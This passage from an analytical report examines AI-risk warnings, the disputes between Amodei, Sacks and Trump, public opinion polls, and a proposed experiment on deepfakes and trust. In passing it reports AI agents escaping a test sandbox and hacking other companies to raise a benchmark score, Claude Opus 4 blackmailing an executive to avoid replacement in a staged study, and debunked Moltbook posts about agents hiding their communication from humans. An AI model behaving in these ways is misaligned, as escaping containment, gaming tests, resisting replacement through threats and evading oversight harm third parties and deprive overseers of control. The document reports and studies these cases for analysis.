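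That concession changes the charge from exaggerating a danger for profit, without believing in it, to believing in it too much because of ideology. Listeners should react differently to the two kinds of warning, because a sincere one is at least evidence of what well-informed insiders think. Critics often make both charges without choosing between them. The opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* in the Washington Examiner argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition, and Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're bad. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic floated the idea of a slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. In September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers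 to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Some of the evidence for the charge of self-interest is poor. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Baker's account was hearsay from unnamed people, which is weak testimony by any of the philosophers' standards.

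### A letter from staff and a call to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

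The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came a week later. It asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). OpenAI backed the idea, saying that AI may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

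Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for this letter. Tools for a slowdown would not require startups to buy permits, and the signatories work for companies that compete fiercely. However, the signatories do share an interest as employees of the industry's leaders, and many presumably own shares.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and because a more capable swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately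 committed to giving evaluators this access. He wrote that Anthropic's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

Sacks replied within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He accused them of wanting the government to lift antitrust law in return so that they could "form a cartel". He also opposed any system of official approval that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, and questioned METR's independence.

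The cartel charge raises the question of whether an agreement between labs to slow down would serve safety or profit. Suppose two leading labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and that if only one slows down, it gains nothing while the other gains 4. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily therefore works only if the labs trust each other or can make a binding agreement. But two companies that want to fix prices face the same incentives, so the need for an agreement cannot show which purpose it serves.

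The terms of the agreement are better evidence. A price-fixing cartel would have little reason to include outside evaluators who report incidents. But Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that keeps every developer in its current place benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is ahead. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

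Karpf's article also shows how little can be concluded from an accusation of self-interest. He accepts that a commercial race is dangerous and favours regulation, and he thinks Amodei's commercial position is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. Sacks uses the same conflict of interest to argue against an approval regime, and neither conclusion depends on whether AI is dangerous.

### The November proposals

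Amodei (2026) answered parts of Sacks's case on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation for the most advanced developers that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also pace the frontier of AI as a whole and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

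*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that new rules should not weaken existing liability and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued. He also says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This removes one of Sacks's objections, since Amodei now explicitly rejects replacing liability with an approval process, but the two still disagree about whether liability is enough.

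There is good economic reason to think liability is not enough, at least for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $965 billion, which was Anthropic's valuation in June, is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $965 billion, or $9.65 billion, so it would take less than a tenth of the damage into account. After an AI takeover, there might also be no courts to enforce liability. Sacks's argument is much stronger for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs its customers a few million dollars. Europe also relies on liability for such harms, with strict liability for standalone software from 9 December.

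Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he offers this as evidence of sincerity. Mowshowitz, who favours stronger safety measures than Amodei does, says the company sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

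### What Trump called a hoax

Trump opposed a slowdown the day after Amodei called for one. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that the US should keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

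On 14 September, Donald Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and said he was exposing the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that he compared this idea to warnings about climate change. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail. According to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026), he asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. He treats their request for rules as suspicious. Courts, however, reason that people rarely make statements against their own interests unless they believe them, and a listener who applied that reasoning might find the request reassuring.

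In these posts, "hoax" refers to a prediction, not to an invented incident or a faked recording. Trump objects that the warnings are exaggerated and that bad people are behind them. Sacks's published objections concern motives, remedies and METR's independence, and in them he does not call evidence of AI misbehaviour fake. Neither man's statements should therefore be counted as a case of the liar's dividend.

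The July incident would also have been difficult to deny. OpenAI disclosed it against its own interest, and the two other companies the agents had broken into could have contradicted a false account. A politician who wanted to dismiss the incident could more easily have called it unimportant than fake.

Part of Trump's argument is compatible with the warnings, since someone could believe that AI might escape human control and still think it would be worse if China developed it first. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, he still argued that strict rules could let China overtake the US.

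Two days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is hard to reconcile with a belief that the risks are imaginary, and it suggests that Trump was attacking government restrictions more than denying that AI could cause harm.

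### Denial and the written word

Most people see AI-risk warnings as text, such as an essay on Amodei's website, a signed letter, a company's account of an incident, or a headline about one of these. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, calling a story false helped politicians more reliably when the story was in text than when it was on video. This suggests that AI-risk warnings usually come in a form that is easy to deny, though the experiments did not test this.

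The inference is limited because the politicians in those experiments were denying embarrassing stories about themselves, and they gained mostly support. The closest parallel is an AI company that denies a leaked written report of its own misconduct. Trump's talk of a conspiracy resembles oppositional rallying, the strategy of blaming one's enemies, so it may well have pleased his supporters, but it did not necessarily make them less afraid of AI. Readers can also confirm that a signed essay is genuine, so critics can attack only its content or its author.

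If the inference is right, it weakens the case against deepfakes, because they have mainly made recordings easier to deny, and recordings are a small part of the evidence about AI risk.

### Forged signatures and false speakers

A forger can also discredit a warning by making a fake that appears to support it. Once somebody exposes the fake, sceptics can use it against everyone who gives the same warning.

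The best-known forgery of this kind was a set of fake signatures, made without synthetic media, on an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The letter asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Its early list of signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with its premise. The institute stopped displaying new names while it checked them. The forgeries embarrassed the organisers but did not remove the letter's main support, because leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio had signed it and it eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures.

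Even a deepfake can give a sound warning. In the BuzzFeed video that Vaccari and Chadwick used in their experiment, a synthetic Barack Obama tells viewers to be more careful about what they trust on the internet, and the video is itself an example of the danger.

A forged video of Hinton predicting that AI will cause a catastrophe next month would be more harmful. A forger could draw on his many recorded interviews, and viewers who already know his views would find the video plausible. He could disown it within hours, which would preserve trust in his real warnings among people who check, but others might remember the failed prediction and hold it against him.

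### Invented misbehaviour

Some reports of AI misbehaviour have also turned out to be untrue. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator because he kept stopping it from destroying its targets. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. The false report seems to have come from a real expert speaking carelessly, not from a forgery.

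The most elaborate case was Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026 and where humans could supposedly only watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion, complained about their owners and discussed how to talk without humans reading. Some well-known technologists treated the site as a glimpse of machines organising themselves.

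Wiz, a cloud security company, soon discovered that the site's badly configured database let outsiders read private data and even change posts. The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or nearly 90 agents per person, and the site had no reliable way to tell an agent from a person pretending to be one. Harlan Stewart looked into three of the most widely shared screenshots about secret communication between agents. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and found that the post in the third did not exist. Stewart, who did some of the best debunking, works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI takeover for many years.

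On Moltbook, people could pass off their own writing as a machine's, the reverse of a deepfake, which passes off a machine's work as a recording of a person. Detectors that look for signs of AI generation don't help here, because the forger wants readers to conclude that AI wrote the text. Many posts probably did come from language models, but an agent that writes about rebellion because its owner told it to is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Readers would need the owner's instructions and the agent's logs to tell these cases apart.

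Staged tests differ from forgeries as long as the researchers say they staged them. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI models managed the email of an invented company. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Critics can fairly object that the researchers designed the situation to leave few other options, and that the result does not show how often a model would do this in a real office. But the model did write the threats, and Anthropic published its code so that others could repeat the test.

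It is hard to tell whether the false stories made people doubt the true ones. Moltbook was the most likely to do so, because it spread widely and was publicly debunked. Yet six months later more than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI supported it. The attacks that followed from Sacks and Trump were about money, China and panic, and they could have made those arguments without Moltbook. This suggests that the exposed fakes did little to shape the political argument, but it is weak evidence about the public, who may remember the robot religion better than the correction.

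## Whom the public trusts about AI danger, and what it believes

Pollsters were already asking Americans about AI in the week of September 2026 when Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's "hoax" post came two days apart. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who had given some of the best-known warnings.

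Both figures can be this high because people can believe a message without trusting the messenger. A shopper who distrusts the butcher, for example, will still believe him when he says the meat has gone off.

### How many people believe the warnings

Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, since someone who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned.

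*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes another survey, in which The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was, in a poll for Politico.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question, in substance | Answers |
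|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13 to 15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

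Most Americans therefore accept that AI might destroy humanity, but far fewer expect it to. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 22% told Politico's pollsters the risk was very small or nonexistent. The 17% who called destruction "almost certain" probably include many who chose the top of the scale to express alarm. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Few people who literally expected AI to kill them would leave it out of their top two issues.

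People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said its speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

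Pew has the longest series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, but it does not ask about catastrophe. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

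### Do people think the companies mean it?

When Quinnipiac asked adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 3% answered "a lot," 21% "some," 29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all." The question did not specify what the leaders were to be trusted with, so a person could answer "none at all" because she thinks they lie or are reckless, or because she dislikes billionaires.

Answers to a narrower question were milder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The countries and year differ from those of Quinnipiac's poll, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of the gap.

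Politico polled Americans about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of respondents said these leaders genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

Landymore calls these sceptics a loud minority and writes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That overstates the poll's findings, because about a quarter of respondents chose neither answer, and a person can think a speaker sincere but wrong. The timing also favoured the companies, since Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei published his essay, when his commercial rivals Altman and Musk had just publicly agreed with him.

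If 74% distrust the AI industry's leaders and about 50% think the leaders' warnings are sincere, then at least 24% must do both, although the two figures come from different polls. Other people see a risk from AI without being convinced that the leaders are sincere. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so this second group made up at least 13% of Americans.

Distrust of AI companies shows most clearly in the policies people support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Support would probably shrink if legislators debated an actual bill, because "independent" and "safety" are appealing words and the question mentioned no drawback except delay. Still, the result fits a public that takes the danger seriously and does not want the companies to judge their own safety.

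Voters have no clear favorite to oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Self-regulation came first because support was split among the other options.

### Whom people trust instead

Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on a national panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In each wave, between 1,500 and 1,700 American adults rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items, such as competence, honesty and willingness to correct mistakes, with higher scores more favourable.

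| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, whole scale | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor ratings mainly to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest. This explanation may be too simple, because the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59) than for unintended consequences (0.52). Competence is much less of a problem. The public seems to think that AI scientists know what they are doing but to doubt that their work will benefit others.

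This low rating partly reflects agreement with the warnings. Someone who has listened to Hinton and concluded that AI research may have terrible unintended consequences will give AI scientists a low score on that item. The survey also asked about AI scientists as a group, which includes both those who build the systems and those who warn about them. A low score therefore does not show that people would disbelieve a warning from an AI scientist.

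Political ideology explained 2% of the variation in people's opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. When Trump compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change, he was attacking a group that conservatives and liberals had rated much more similarly than they rated climate scientists.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources were university scientists who study AI, international bodies, researchers at non-profits, and independent technology journalists, while one person in five trusted nobody. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and has an interest in showing that the public wants restrictions on advanced AI.

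The sponsor's interest matters less for this ranking than for the policy questions, where the wording could push people towards caution. For example, before answering those questions, respondents read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The ranking also agrees with Quinnipiac's result, as both put independence from the companies first. But the non-profit researchers in the ranking include the institute's own allies, and the pollster did not ask people to distinguish non-profits that campaign from those that only do research.

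Bryson Gillette also concludes that people who know more about AI recognise its risks more readily. Among people who took its quiz on current AI abilities, 79% of high scorers thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This reasoning is partly circular, because the quiz covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believed researchers' reports of such behaviour scored higher, so the scores partly reflected trust in the warnings.

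### What a warning does to its readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings change opinions about AI danger. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

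The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If answers had a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.2, as they often do on such scales, these increases are roughly 0.2 SD. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, about half as large as the five-point result relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So a few headlines change belief modestly, about as much as warnings about fakes change belief in news.

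Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign of this, and people stayed more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction whichever headlines they read. The experiment varied only the content of the headlines, so it cannot show whether the same warning would work better from a professor than from a chief executive.

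Hoes and Gilardi's study also involved synthetic media. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all the groups would read similar prose, and participants became more worried about AI after reading the rewritten headlines.

People who believe a warning may still not act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

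This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but some theme has to come last even if people find all six convincing. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average considerably. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist, and without that message its average was zero, the midpoint. The result is good evidence that messages about jobs and children move people more than messages about extinction, but poor evidence about whether people believe extinction is possible.

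Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any personal connection, but they did not test any of these causes. A simpler explanation is that people believe the warning to some extent but see nothing they can do about it. That would also fit Jain's finding that 25% of voters think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher.

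Learning what AI can do seems to make some people trust it less. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans short reports of progress in linguistics, medicine and dating. Half read about AI advances, such as GPT-4 or chatbot companions, and half read about non-AI advances in the same fields. Readers trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. In linguistics, where the AI report described machines that write and translate, fear explained more of the gap than anything else the researchers measured. Lower trust in AI would make people more likely to believe a warning about it, even if they didn't trust the company issuing the warning any more than before.

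### Why concern is high where trust is low

Distrust of AI companies may itself increase fear of AI. A person who thinks these companies are careless has good reason to expect their products to be dangerous, without taking anyone's word for it. If so, a further loss of trust in companies would increase concern. The last claim in the chain, that people who trust experts and companies less will believe AI-risk warnings less, would then be backwards for companies.

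Quinnipiac's totals do not show whether concern about AI differs between people who trust the companies' leaders and people who do not. The 73% and the 74% add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must have been both concerned and distrustful. But the totals would be the same if everybody who trusted the leaders was concerned, or if nobody who trusted them was. The published summary does not compare concern between the two groups.

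A second possibility is that events have confirmed the warnings. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and many people have encountered a cloned voice or been fooled by a fake video. Someone whose grandmother has paid bail money to a scammer posing as her grandson can believe AI is dangerous without hearing it from Geoffrey Hinton. The 52% who fear human misuse of AI most may well include many such people.

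Average levels of concern have hardly moved as events have accumulated, though, which suggests that events are not driving them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February 2026, and the Associated Press poll found 64% in October, after the July breakout. Quinnipiac's share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had barely changed since March. Even the belief that AI poses an existential threat does not appear to be new. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 61% of adults held it, close to the 63% in Politico's poll three years later.

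The questions differ, so these comparisons could miss a moderate rise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids that problem by putting identical questions to largely the same people twice. The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42% in early spring to 39% in early summer, a change well within the margin of error. But the second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI revealed the breakout.

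The third explanation is that the public hears the warnings from people it trusts. University researchers, a group that includes Hinton and Bengio, top the Future of Life Institute's ranking. They would also do better than company bosses on Goldman's tests, at least on interests. Yet company leaders' warnings also seem to have an effect. Axios (2026) reported in May that AI executives' predictions of job losses were fuelling Americans' apprehension, but this was its interpretation of a Harris poll, which had not tested the claim.

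Of the three explanations, the idea that distrust causes fear best accounts for the odd pairing of the two numbers, because it predicts that both will be high. Trusted outsiders could explain why people believe the warnings, but not why they think so badly of the companies. Recent events probably explain less than one would guess, because people were already this worried before most of them happened. None of these judgements is based on an experiment, and all three causes could affect the same person.

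### Why polls cannot isolate the effect of fakes

Fakes might change any of these numbers, but nobody could tell from the polls, because every respondent lives in a country full of synthetic media and there is no unexposed group for comparison. If years of fakes had persuaded 10% of adults that AI is dangerous and made another 10% stop believing anything they hear about it, Quinnipiac would report the same 73% as if nobody had ever made a deepfake.

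Opinion trends cannot isolate the effect of synthetic media, because too much else has changed at once. In Pew's series, concern among Americans under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The rise among young people could reflect more encounters with fakes online, but it could also reflect worry about work. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

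The partisan split over AI risk has also reversed since 2023. In that year's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump's voters thought AI threatened civilisation, against 60% of Biden's. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 70% of Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov (2026) found only a small gap around the start of June, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll in October, about three-quarters of Democrats said it was advancing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did.

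Trump's "hoax" posts came between those last two polls, and Republicans may have followed his lead. The different pollsters and wordings could account for part of the change. Even so, this four-month shift is much larger than any that a year of better fakes seems to have caused. A researcher looking only at the trend among Republicans might blame deepfakes for the effect of Trump's posts.

Asking people how many fakes they have seen would not help much either, since those who notice fakes probably differ from others in many ways. The closest thing to such a comparison does not fit the common worry that fakes lower trust. Walter and colleagues found that Americans who used social media more, where fakes are most common, rated AI scientists slightly higher, by 0.07 points in 2025 for each step on the exposure scale, after controlling for ideology and other media habits. But the association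 is tiny, and they measured media habits in March 2023, before most of today's fakes existed.

Many people connect AI with unreliable information. In the Annenberg Center's summer survey, 51% expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, and 12% expected it to help. This shows that they have absorbed one warning about AI, but not whether they now discount the others.

### The missing experiment

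A direct test of the worry would expose people to fakes at random and then measure whether they believe an AI-risk warning. Weikmann, Wolf and their colleagues showed people fakes but then asked about recordings or media. Hoes and Gilardi showed people warnings about AI but no fakes, and Nikolova and Angrisani compared news of AI with news of other science. None of these studies combines the two steps, though another may, so the last link in the chain lacks the kind of evidence that the earlier links have.

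A good experiment would start by showing half the participants real clips and the other half fakes. The clips would be short and on subjects unrelated to AI, such as a politician's speech or a storm. The researchers would then tell everyone truthfully which kind they had seen, because participants who didn't notice a fake would have no reason for doubt.

Participants would then read a warning from the head of an AI company, the same warning from an independent scientist, or no warning. Researchers can keep the words identical without lying to anyone by using a statement that both groups signed and changing only whose signature they show. In May 2023, company heads and leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

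Participants would then answer three questions: whether the speaker really gave the warning, whether the speaker is honest and knows the subject, and whether AI poses such a risk. These correspond to doubt about the channel, the speaker and the content. The study also needs a group that reads no warning, because fakes might frighten people about AI directly, and only a comparison with that group can separate this effect from a change in how well the warning works.

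| Result among people who saw fakes | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More doubt that the speaker said it, same belief in the danger | Doubt about recordings does not reach the message |
| Less belief in the danger after either warning | The worry is right |
| Less belief after the company's warning only | People fall back on independent experts |
| More belief in the danger, even with no warning | Fakes act as evidence of what AI can do |

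The study would have to be large. The effect of a few clips is likely to be small; the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz lowered trust in each news outlet by only about 0.05 SD. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from wanting to detect a true effect four times out of five. With d = 0.1 this gives about 1,570 people in each group. An effect of 0.05 SD would take four times as many, about 6,270.

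That is enough to learn whether fakes change belief in the danger overall. Learning whether they weaken the warning takes more people, because it means comparing how much the warning adds to belief after real clips with how much it adds after fakes. Each of these two differences has its own random error, so the number per group doubles to about 3,140. A study with six groups, for two kinds of clip and three kinds of message, would need about 18,800 people.

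Asking people about AI risk some weeks beforehand would reduce the sample needed, because researchers could adjust for much of the difference in how worried people already were. In the Annenberg panel, answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two rounds. If answers to the new questions were as stable, the sample could shrink by the square of that correlation, about 41%, to roughly 11,100. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many people for their three experiments, so an ordinary research grant could cover the cost.

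Researchers should question everyone again after a week, since the effects of misinformation warnings in the American study by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues had vanished by then. They should also show some participants the warning as a video and others as text, because Choi's results suggest that doubt about video may not spread to other formats. Even a perfect version of this experiment would miss any change that years of fakes have already made in everyone, as the experiments on trust in news do.
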